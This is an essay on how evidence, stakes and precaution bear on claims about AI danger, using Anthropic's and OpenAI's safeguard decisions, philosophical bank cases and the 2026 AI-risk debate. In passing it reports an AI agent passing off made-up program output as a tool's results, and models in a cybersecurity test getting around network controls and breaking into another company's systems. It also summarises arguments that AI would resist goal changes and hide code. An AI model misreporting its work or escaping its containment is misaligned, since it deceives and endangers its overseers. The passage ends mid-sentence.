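Whether it sounds odd to say that you presume something you don't believe depends on the kind of presumption. Engel's title comes from the journalist Henry Morton Stanley, who was searching for the missing explorer David Livingstone in 1871 when he met an elderly white man in the village of Ujiji and said, "Dr. Livingstone, I presume?" Stanley had good evidence that the man was Livingstone, and it would have been strange for him to add that he didn't believe it. But a judge can sensibly presume that a defendant is innocent while privately thinking otherwise. Engel says that a person can be right to presume a claim even with a relatively low credence in it.

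Ruth's objection is partly correct, though. If Colin thought there was no chance of catastrophe, he would have no reason to pay for tests whose only purpose is to prevent one. His support suggests that he puts the chance above the action threshold for testing, which was 1% in the earlier example. That is a degree of belief, but a much weaker one than believing that a catastrophe will happen.

Acceptance may also gradually turn into belief. People who spend years planning for dangerous models might begin to treat their planning assumption as a finding. Colin could guard against this by writing down his estimate of the danger separately from his reasons for the safeguard, and changing the estimate only when he gets new evidence.

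### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for earlier models. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model would reach the relevant capability threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until then, Anthropic had used its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. For ASL-3, it added classifiers, AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful information. It also tightened security to keep thieves from copying the model.

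Anthropic knew that Opus 4 was clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. These results didn't show that Opus 4 could give a beginner significant help with a weapon, but Anthropic could not rule that out. Anthropic did rule out the need for the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

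According to Anthropic, the higher standard applied to a model that had reached the threshold and, by default, to one that the company had not yet determined was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had the practical burden of making that determination before it could use the weaker protections. It had met that burden for Sonnet 3.7 but not for Opus 4.

Anthropic also had reasons for using stronger protections that didn't depend on the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them through use.

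Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. That condition doesn't quite match the default, because a model just below the threshold has not passed it but may not be sufficiently far below it. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4 was in that position, it would have been unclear whether the stronger protections should stay.

Whether a company has found a model dangerous or is only treating it as dangerous can affect the company's other promises. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and asked whether the difference meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. A company that promises to do something once a model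 reaches a threshold could treat a model as dangerous, take credit for its caution, and still say the promise did not yet apply. The company can prevent this by stating in advance whether the promise also covers models it has been unable to show are below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a remote computer. OpenAI classed a model as having High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but was treating it as High capability as a precaution.

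The test results were mixed. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the literature. It answered four correctly, while an earlier OpenAI model, o3, averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on questions about fixing virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert at correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols. When SecureBio asked it to use a biological design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute programs, and passed off their output as the tool's results.

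OpenAI also asked seven experts to try the agent. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

Because the previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, OpenAI considered the improvements together. Each one could look minor, but together they might carry a model over the threshold, which is a good reason for caution near it. If a company demanded proof of a dangerous jump at every release, it might never find one, even if its latest model was far more capable than its first.

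Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said the company couldn't be sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. He still thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing requests that might be intended to help produce a biological weapon and flagging potentially unsafe requests for experts to review.

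OpenAI presented the High classification as a decision about this particular launch, whereas Anthropic was applying a written default. But OpenAI soon used nearly the same words to explain why it was treating its model gpt-5-thinking as High. In both cases, inconclusive evidence led to the stronger safeguards. The reason for the safeguards was that each model might be able to help a novice, so good evidence that it could not would have removed that reason.

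### What outsiders can infer from the safeguards

Someone who hears that two leading AI companies have tightened their safeguards against biological weapons may conclude that the companies found something dangerous. How much the decision shows depends on the rule behind it. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% credence that a model has passed a danger threshold, and then learns that the company has applied stronger safeguards. With invented numbers, two possible rules would give very different results:

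| Company's rule | Chance of safeguards if the model has passed | Chance of safeguards if it hasn't | Outsider's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply them unless tests show that the model is well below the threshold | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| Apply them only if tests show that the model has passed | 50% | 2% | 86% |

Under the precautionary rule, the safeguards are weak evidence of danger because the company would often apply them to harmless models too. The more cautious the company is, the weaker this evidence becomes. A decision not to apply the safeguards would be stronger evidence of safety, and should lower the outsider's credence that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%.

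A company's test results are better evidence of whether a model is dangerous than its decision to apply safeguards. An outsider who has seen the results learns little more from the safeguards, unless the company knows something it hasn't published. Treating the results and the safeguards as separate reasons to think the model is dangerous counts some of the same evidence twice, because the company applied the safeguards partly in response to the results.

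New doubts about a test can also weaken the belief that an AI is dangerous without removing the reason for precautions. Suppose somebody finds that ChatGPT agent got a high score on a biology test by looking up the answers online, a problem that OpenAI discusses in its system card. People who thought the agent was dangerous because of that score should become less confident. But OpenAI would not have to drop its safeguards unless the remaining evidence made the danger unlikely enough to do without them. Like Anne after she learns about the April Fool's joke, OpenAI would have lost some evidence but still be uncertain.

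### How to criticize a precaution

OpenAI adopted the safeguards because the evidence was unclear, and its rule did not require definitive evidence. A skeptic therefore can't show that OpenAI had no good reason for them just by pointing out that it admitted lacking such evidence. The skeptic would have to show that the agent was obviously too unreliable to help a novice, or else argue against the rule.

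There are reasonable arguments against this rule. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, as Anthropic acknowledges. A virology student might lose useful help because of a danger that doesn't exist. If this happened often and the safeguards stopped few malicious users, the rule could do more harm than good. A skeptic could also object that a model will rarely be clearly safe, so a company would almost never lift the precaution.

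The security nonprofit NTI defended OpenAI's approach as a good practice for other developers because the company had acted without definitive evidence. Later proof that ChatGPT agent was harmless would not refute that view, just as finding the engine sound would not mean the airline was wrong to delay its flight. NTI would have to reconsider if such precautions regularly did more harm than good.

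Ruth could instead criticize the companies for not being cautious enough. Both responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards, but they released their models without waiting until they knew more. She could agree with their reading of every test and still think they should have waited. Colin could reply that the safeguards had made the models safe enough to release. To settle that, Ruth and Colin would need to know how easily people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic's testers had already found a few potentially effective ways to do so, and the company said it had identified fixes for them.

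## Whether higher stakes make it harder to know

Suppose Colin tells Ruth he knows that the company's next model is safe. She asks how he can know this when a mistake could kill thousands of people. Colin answers that the number of people at risk doesn't affect how good his evidence is.

If the consequences of a mistake affect only what people should do, Colin is right. But some philosophers would side with Ruth because they defend *pragmatic encroachment*, the thesis that whether someone knows a claim can depend on what is at stake for them, even if their evidence stays the same. Their opponents, often called purists, think knowledge depends only on things that bear on whether the claim is true, such as the quality of the evidence. If the purists are wrong, Colin may need more support to say "I know it's safe" when more lives depend on it, and his epistemic burden is partly practical.

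### The bank cases

Schroeder (2008), in *stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of 'knows'*, quotes two stories that the philosopher Jason Stanley published in 2005. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday and plan to deposit their paychecks, but the lines at the bank are very long. Two weeks ago, Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday.

- **Low stakes:** they have no bills coming due. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, so they can come back then.
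- **High stakes:** they have a bill coming due and very little in their account, so they must deposit the money by Saturday. Sarah points out that banks change their hours. Hannah admits that she doesn't know the bank will be open.

Hannah seems to be right both times, although she is relying on the same memory. Stanley concludes that she knows in the first story but not in the second, because an error in the second would have worse consequences for her.

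Keith DeRose, who invented the original bank cases in 1992, explains them differently. He thinks the stakes change what people mean by "know". In a conversation where more depends on the answer, a person has to meet a higher standard to count as knowing it. On this view, called *contextualism*, Colin could be right when he says he knows the model is safe, and Ruth could also be right when she says he doesn't, because they would be applying different standards to the same evidence.

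### The argument from knowledge to action

Two stories about a bank are a thin basis for a theory of knowledge. Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, give an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to them. It has three premises:

1. People can know things without being certain of them.
2. If someone isn't certain of a claim, high enough stakes can make it unreasonable to act as if it were true.
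3. If someone knows which of their options will turn out best, they are justified in taking it.

Suppose stakes never affect knowledge. Hannah knows in the low-stakes story that the bank will be open, so she also knows it in the high-stakes story. She knows too that if the bank will be open, coming back tomorrow is her best option. She therefore knows that coming back tomorrow is best, and by the third premise she may drive home. But by the second premise she should go in and check, because even a small chance of missing the bill is too much. She can't be justified in doing both, so Fantl and McGrath conclude that in the high-stakes story she doesn't know the bank will be open.

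Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* describes a more extreme case from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. You hear your partner's voice in the next room, so you know your partner is at home. Someone then offers you a bet. You get a piece of candy if your partner is at home and a thousand years of torture if not. If you still know your partner is at home, you can ignore the possibility of torture, and the bet is just free candy. But nobody should take the bet, so Weatherson thinks the offer destroys your knowledge.

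The second premise is hard to reject, since it explains why an airline delays a flight over an engine that is probably fine. Most objections are to the other two premises.

If knowledge requires certainty, Hannah doesn't know in either story, and the stakes make no difference. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2019) write that they would gladly give up encroachment if somebody could defend this view. They accept encroachment "reluctantly" because they think requiring certainty leaves people knowing far too little.

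The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (2019) that believing something strictly requires certainty, but that people usually talk about belief loosely, much as they say a meeting starts at three when it starts at two minutes past. If talk about knowledge is loose in the same way, Hannah is close enough to certain to be said to know the bank's hours when little depends on them, but not when the bill is due. The stakes would then affect how loosely people may speak, but not whether she knows. A drawback of this view is that hardly anyone, strictly speaking, knows when their bank is open.

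A purist can say that Hannah knows the bank will be open but should check anyway. In 2008, Jessica Brown gave a well-known example of someone who seems to know something but shouldn't act on it without checking. A surgeon examined a patient in the morning and found that the left kidney was diseased. She looks at the records again before operating, and a student asks whether she has forgotten which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course the surgeon knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because taking out the wrong kidney would be terrible.

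Fantl and McGrath find it strange to separate knowledge from action in this way. They imagine someone who checks the thickness of the ice on a frozen pond in order to decide whether to walk across it or go around. If that person then knows the ice will hold, it would be odd to leave that knowledge out of the decision.

The purist might answer that knowing the ice will hold does count, but the danger of falling in outweighs it. Fantl and McGrath reply that nobody reasons like this. People weigh the taste of ice cream against its effect on their health, but they don't weigh the fact that the ice will hold them against the chance that it won't. Once they take that chance seriously, they stop treating it as a fact that the ice will hold.

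*Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* (McGrath, 2018) examines two versions of the purist's answer. In one, Hannah's knowledge gives her a reason to go home, but the stakes defeat that reason. In the other, the reason survives, but acting on it would show a bad character trait, such as recklessness. McGrath argues that neither version avoids the conclusion that stakes affect knowledge.

The surgeon is still a problem for Fantl and McGrath, because the nurse's remark sounds natural. They could say that the nurse means only that the surgeon is confident and very probably right. A purist could instead follow Boyd (2016), who argues in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action* that people who deny knowledge in high-stakes cases may really be judging whether someone acts responsibly given what that person knows. On that reading, Ruth is fairly criticizing what Colin proposes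 to do, though she has phrased her question as a criticism of what he knows.

### Stakes and options

Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, Practical Adequacy, and Stakes*, show that the argument for encroachment doesn't match its common slogan, "the higher the stakes, the harder it is to know". The argument relies on what they call *practical adequacy*. Someone's grounds for a claim are practically adequate if becoming certain of it would not change what they should do. Hannah's grounds are adequate in the low-stakes story, where she should go home either way, but not in the high-stakes story, where certainty would save her from standing in line.

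Practical adequacy can change even when being wrong would be just as bad. In one of Anderson and Hawthorne's cases, Jones urgently needs to deposit a check, so he should stand in line on Friday. Then he learns that doing so would make him miss his son's birthday party. If the party matters enough, he should now come back on Saturday, just as he should if he were certain the bank would be open then. His grounds for believing that it will be open have become practically adequate. This raises the question of whether he came to know the bank's opening hours by hearing about a party.

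Fantl and McGrath answer that they never accepted the slogan as a general rule. They claim only that in some pairs of cases, a difference in stakes makes a difference to knowledge. They also now prefer a different test, which is whether a claim is well enough supported for someone to rely on it. By that test, Jones still doesn't know that the bank will be open, because he may decide to risk it but can't take it for granted.

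Hannah would also apparently regain her knowledge if she learned that she didn't need the money until the following Thursday, even though she had found out nothing about the bank. Fantl and McGrath admit that this is counterintuitive. They compare it to someone who reads leaked emails that incriminate a politician and then learns that they were forged. It seems too quick for that person to go straight back to knowing that the politician is honest, but most philosophers would allow that they can. The comparison is imperfect, because the reader has learned something about the emails.

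Schroeder adds that stakes matter only when a person can put off making up their mind. In his version, it is twenty minutes to noon on Saturday, and only one of the bank's two branches is open until noon. Hannah and Sarah have time to try only one. Hannah remembers finding the Chapala Street branch open two weeks ago and says she knows that branch is the open one. Her claim seems as good with a bill coming due as without one, because she would miss the deposit if she didn't make up her mind, just as she would if she chose the wrong branch.

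"High stakes" can also mean several things. *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann 2024) distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. For an AI company, a lot could depend on whether its model is dangerous, on whether the company knows it is, or on what it does with the model. Someone who says the stakes are too high for Colin to know anything should at least say which kind they mean.

### What people say about the bank

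Philosophers who used the bank cases expected ordinary speakers to share their judgments. The simplest way to test this is to tell people the stories and ask for their judgments.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, did this with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each participant read one version of a story about Bob, who tells his wife he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. In one version the deposit isn't urgent. In the other, an important check will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday. The researchers excluded the roughly one-fifth of participants who misidentified how important the deposit was. Among the rest, 85% said Bob's statement was true when little was at stake, and 82% when a lot was.

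People might have agreed with Bob only because they were seeing things from his point of view, so the researchers also asked whether Bob knew or only thought he knew. The figures fell to 63% and 58%, but the gap was still tiny.

Another method is to ask how much evidence a person needs. Ángel Pinillos told people about Peter, a student who is checking a paper for typos, and asked how many times he has to proofread it before he knows there are none. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a lot. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found the same effect after replacing "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", which weakens the result as evidence for encroachment. Guessing that a paper has no typos doesn't require reading it five times, so the participants were probably saying how careful Peter ought to be.

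Porter, Barr and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, tested the effect of stakes in 17 populations across 11 countries and 14 languages. They found no effect when they held the evidence fixed and asked whether someone knew, but they found one when they asked how much evidence the person needed to know. They conclude that people ascribe knowledge differently from how they think they should.

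Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, introduced a third method, in which people can take back a claim to know. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated and extended their experiment. Participants imagined driving past the bank with a colleague, Peter, and saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow". Then their partner phoned about dinner and watering the plants, about a very important bill, or about a sign at another branch saying it no longer opened on Saturdays. Participants then said whether they stood by their claim. Other participants said whether they stood by a claim that Peter knew. In a second experiment, Shurakov first let people choose whether to claim knowledge, and continued only with those who did.

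| Subject of the phone call | Took back "I know" | Took back "Peter knows" | Took back "I know" after choosing to say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner and plants | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| An important bill | 53% | 61% | 43% |
| A sign about Saturday closing | 95% | 94% | 95% |

This is a much larger effect than Rose and colleagues found, and Shurakov thinks it is a serious problem for purists. The results about Peter are also awkward for Stanley, because the bill is the participant's and nothing has changed for Peter. Contextualism explains these results better, since the speaker's standards have gone up.

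A purist can still point out that standing by a claim means vouching for it. Someone might be unwilling to vouch for the bank's hours once their partner is depending on that information, without thinking they were ignorant a minute earlier. Dinges and Zakkou have argued against some explanations of this kind, so the question is open.

Together, the experiments make the bank cases weaker evidence for encroachment than they once seemed, because most people still say that Bob knows. They weaken Fantl and McGrath's argument much less, because its premises are about what knowledge allows people to do.

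### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute half a century earlier. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments, because they accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on "how serious a mistake would be". He thought people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

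Rudner's claim is about accepting a hypothesis, which he treated as something scientists at least sometimes choose to do. This makes his claim easier to defend than the view that higher stakes make it harder to know, because people can accept a hypothesis without believing it.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, and a doctor wants to give it to children while a vet wants to give it to animals. If the scientist has to accept or reject the batch, one standard must serve for both uses, and it will probably be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should just report the probability that the batch is free of live virus. The doctor and the vet can then each decide based on how bad their own mistakes would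 be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a second hypothesis about it. But the scientist still has to decide when to stop testing and what to write down, and those choices have consequences.

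Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees that Rudner's critics found faults in his argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. One reason is that these scientists may have to report their findings in categories less precise than their beliefs. For example, an AI tester's confidence that a model is harmless might lie somewhere between 94% and 99%, but the reporting form might offer only "low concern" and "high concern". To choose between them, the tester has to consider which error would be worse, or follow a rule written by somebody who did.

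Jeffrey's advice is therefore hard to follow perfectly. But a tester who writes "94% to 99%" next to the box gives readers much more information than one who only ticks it, and readers who disagree about how bad a mistake would be can still use the same report.

### The same model, released in two ways

Suppose a company's testers are 98% confident that a new model cannot help a novice make a weapon. The company first plans to give the model only to a small team of vetted researchers. Then it considers publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could copy them and run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could never take them back.

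The company could run one more round of tests, and the delay would be a loss of 1 unit. This simplified example uses invented losses and assumes that the tests would certainly reveal whether the model can help a novice, and that the company would then prevent the harm.

| | Vetted team only | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the model cannot help a novice | 98% | 98% |
| Loss if it can | 5 | 1,000 |
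| Expected loss from skipping the tests | 2% × 5 = 0.1 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 |
| Cost of the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Skip the tests | Run the tests |

The tests are worth running for the vetted team only if the chance that the model can help a novice is above 20%, but for published weights a 0.1% chance is enough.

Suppose that the model can't help a novice, and that 98% confidence is enough for knowledge when little is at stake. A defender of encroachment would say that the company knows the model can't help a novice while it plans to give the model to the vetted team, but stops knowing it when it decides to publish. A purist would say that the company knows it in both cases but should still run the tests before publishing. Someone who thinks knowledge requires certainty would reject the second assumption and say that the company never knew it.

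They can all accept every number in the table and recommend the same tests, so the company doesn't have to settle what knowledge is before it decides what to do.

Losing knowledge that the model is safe doesn't make the model more likely to be dangerous. The credence that it can help a novice is 2% in both columns. Ruth could therefore be right that Colin doesn't know the model is safe, but she would still be wrong to conclude that it is probably dangerous.

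Publishing the weights makes a weapon more likely, because if the model can help novices, many more of them will be able to use it. This is an effect of wider access and doesn't change what the model can do. It would be the same if purists were right that the stakes don't affect whether someone knows something.

#### Knowing that a model is dangerous

High stakes can also keep someone from knowing that a model is dangerous. Suppose many hospitals use a different model, and testers are 98% confident that it *can* help a novice make a weapon. If the company only has to add a filter that slightly annoys users, it can act on that finding without further checks.

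But suppose the company is deciding whether to shut the model down permanently. If the model is harmless, this would cause a loss of 500 units, mostly to patients. The company could instead restrict access for a week, which would contain the danger, and repeat the tests, for a total loss of 5 units. Given a 2% chance that the model is harmless, the expected loss from shutting it down is 10 units, so the company should restrict access and repeat the tests first. By Fantl and McGrath's reasoning, the company doesn't yet know that the model is dangerous, at least while it faces that decision. The model is still probably dangerous, though, and the company should keep access restricted in the meantime.

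Schroeder's account explains why encroachment works in both directions. He points out that wrongly believing a claim can have very different consequences from wrongly believing its denial. In the bank case, wrongly believing that the bank will be open means missing the bill, while wrongly believing that it will be closed means standing in line. The harm a belief would cause if it were false is a reason against holding it. Ruth can use the harm of a catastrophe to question whether Colin knows that AI is safe, and Colin can use the harm of a long halt to question whether Ruth knows that it is dangerous. If both harms are serious and Ruth and Colin can both wait for more evidence, perhaps neither of them knows.

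Aijaz and colleagues said that people who care only about the truth should hold a claim and its denial to the same standard. Schroeder's view conflicts with this, because he would allow different standards for belief itself. He goes further with a case he admits is controversial, in which Hannah and Sarah are on a game show and must say whether the bank will be open tomorrow. A correct answer doubles their winnings. They lose everything if they wrongly say it will be open, but keep what they have if they wrongly say it will be closed. Schroeder's account implies that it can be more rational for Hannah to believe the bank will be closed than open, even if her evidence favors its being open.

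It seems better to say that she should *answer* "no". If she has $100,000 and is 60% confident that the bank will be open, answering "yes" is worth $120,000 on average and answering "no" is worth $140,000. She can answer "no" and still think the bank will probably be open, just as Anne takes an umbrella on a day that will probably stay dry. Using Schroeder's reasoning to believe that an AI model is dangerous, against the balance of the evidence, would be unnecessary in the same way.

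#### Could stakes change the probability too?

Stanley thinks higher stakes can, in a sense, reduce a person's evidence. He accepts the view that a person's evidence consists of everything they know. As long as Hannah, the bank customer in his example, knows that the bank will be open, that fact is part of her evidence, and its probability for her is 1. When the stakes rise and she stops knowing it, the probability drops below 1.

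If Stanley is right, the company in the example was entitled to treat the probability of danger as zero until somebody suggested publishing the weights. Fantl and McGrath reject this kind of view. They point out that if someone offers you a large bet that a die will come up six, the offer doesn't make a six less likely or the other numbers more likely. They see no reason why this should change for probabilities close to 1.

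Gao writes that some other philosophers think practical considerations can affect rational credences. For example, Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic argue that such considerations can help determine a person's prior when the person has no specific information. Their argument could apply to AI catastrophe, where direct evidence is scarce.

The standard objection is that someone whose credences change with the stakes can be led into a sure loss. Suppose Ruth is 2% confident that a model is dangerous, and sells a $2 ticket that pays $100 if it is. The company then announces that it will publish the weights. Ruth learns nothing new about what the model can do, but because the stakes are higher, she raises her credence to 10% and buys the ticket back for $10. She has lost $8 whether or not the model is dangerous.

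Ruth could avoid this by choosing a cautious prior and changing it only in response to evidence. But if she had already raised her estimate because a catastrophe would be so bad, she would count the same harm twice when she multiplied that estimate by the size of the loss.

Colin should be careful about saying "we know it's safe". If encroachment is true, this could be true when the company plans to keep the model in a laboratory but false when it publishes the weights, even though the test results are the same. Even if encroachment is false, listeners may take the statement as permission to rely on the model for purposes the testers never considered. Colin could instead say "We are 98% confident that it can't help a novice make a weapon", which Ruth can use for either decision.

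## How arguers mistake one burden for the other

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

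Hubinger's figure is about what AI will do, while Coxon's accusation is about how two companies are behaving. In the public argument that followed, people often used evidence about one of these questions to settle the other. Doing so takes an extra premise, which they usually left out:

| Argument | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The danger is unproven, so nothing should be done. | Nobody should take precautions against a danger until someone has proved it. |
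| The stakes are huge, so the danger is probable. | The worse an outcome would be, the likelier it is. |
| Safety is unproven, so AI is dangerous. | Systems that nobody has proved safe are usually dangerous. |
| The proposed measure is unjustified, so the risk is not real. | If the risk were real, the measure would be justified. |

None of these premises is true in general. But each argument has a version that works, and the people who use it may have that version in mind.

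### "The danger is unproven, so nothing should be done"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a well-known demand for proof in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked people who feared extinction from AI what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone". He complained that their only answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He also argued that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they could.

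Andreessen's questions are good ones to ask about a prediction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone should be able to say what would make them less sure, and "you can't prove it won't happen" is no reason to expect it. But the questions support building AI as fast as possible only if people should ignore a danger until someone has tested whether it is real. Hardly anyone accepts that rule elsewhere. If an employee loses a key, a bank changes the lock without first forming a theory about who picked it up.

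Andreessen's question about the danger zone can also be read as a request for a warning sign, so that people would know when to stop waiting. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, suggest several. They argue that an AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran by themselves. Each major step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

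If Richards and colleagues are right, it could make sense to put off expensive measures until the evidence is stronger. The argument for waiting would be sound as long as warning signs came before the harm and people recognized them in time to act.

Checkpoints may be difficult to recognize. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into some of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Coxon said that incidents like this had helped prompt him to speak out. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon and Hubinger saw such break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while others saw a faster version of an old computer-security problem. Anyone who wants to wait for a checkpoint should therefore say in advance what would count as one, because otherwise they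 can't answer Andreessen's question either.

With another premise, the argument would be sound against some measures but not others. Many people think a law that forces others to stop what they are doing needs a stronger public justification than a precaution people take for themselves. Andreessen could then say that an untested hypothesis is too weak a basis for a government ban. The same hypothesis could still justify a company in isolating its own test systems better.

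Some security experts made this more modest kind of recommendation after Coxon resigned. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits declined to predict the future and readily admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. He told Hall that if the immediate risk was AI agents touching systems they shouldn't, better security might be an easier place to start. The previous month, more than 100 organizations had signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyberdefense, which they could support without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

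### "The stakes are huge, so the danger is probable"

People who warn about AI rarely make this argument outright, but some of what they say invites it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball quotes Coxon as writing that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". If "level of danger" means expected harm, Coxon could easily be right. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths. A 90% chance of killing 10,000 people comes to only 9,000, although it is much more likely to end in disaster.

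If a reader takes "level of danger" to mean probability, though, Coxon seems to be saying that AI is more likely to end in disaster than anything else people do. Hubinger's estimate doesn't support that, because at only slightly above 10% it still leaves humanity an almost 90% chance of getting through the decade.

The word "extreme" causes the same trouble. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writes that some of the most extreme views of risk had reached the public, and describes them as "moderate probabilities of mass extinction". These views are extreme mainly in the outcome they consider.

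Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. It compares this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. That risk would be reason enough to refuse to fly on those planes, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they will probably crash.

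Estimates can also become more alarming as people repeat them. Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, to about 2036. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) summarizes it as over 10% "this decade", which a reader could take to mean by 2030. That would be a stronger claim, because it assigns the same probability to less than half the time.

Richards and colleagues accuse people who worry about extinction of making an AI version of Pascal's wager. They describe the original as the argument that the consequences of not believing in God are so bad that belief is rational whether or not God exists. Anyone who believed in AI catastrophe for that reason would be concluding that AI is dangerous directly from how much is at stake.

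The accusation doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a prediction about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about human survival. Ball calls the view in the book "terrified (and some say terrifying)". That description may be fair, but a critic still has to address Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting everyone to die.

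The easiest way to repair the argument from stakes is to change its conclusion. Huge stakes can justify guarding against a fairly unlikely danger, as the formula for action thresholds shows.

A second repair adds the premise that a more capable AI could do more harm if something went wrong and might also be harder to stop, so the stakes and the probability would rise together. But a more capable AI might also be better at understanding what people want, so anyone who argues this way has to explain why the difficulty of stopping it would matter more. Either way, the evidence for danger would come from what the AI could do rather than from how bad the outcome would be.

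### "Safety is unproven, so AI is dangerous"

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people would consider the lack of a plan enough reason not to build a superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A hiker without a map may reach the hut safely or fall off a cliff, depending on the terrain.

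Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, expects people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, according to Axios. He wrote that most people could then die. If he is right, the lack of a plan is strong evidence of danger.

Christiano's premise needs support too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for it. It is hard to specify exactly what people want an AI to do, just as King Midas failed to foresee that his wish would turn his food to gold. Almost any goal would also give an AI a reason to keep itself running, gain resources, and stop people from changing the goal. People might be unable to correct an AI that was far more intelligent than they are.

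A critic can dispute any of these steps, but they are about how AI would behave. Pointing out that nobody has proved AI safe would be much less informative.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues from the premise that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs what he said on the Lex Fridman podcast. He compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, and said that guaranteeing it would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He added that a system that could modify itself might store parts of its code where nobody would check.

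Suppose Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The remaining risk could still be large or small. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% each year, the chance of at least one within a century is
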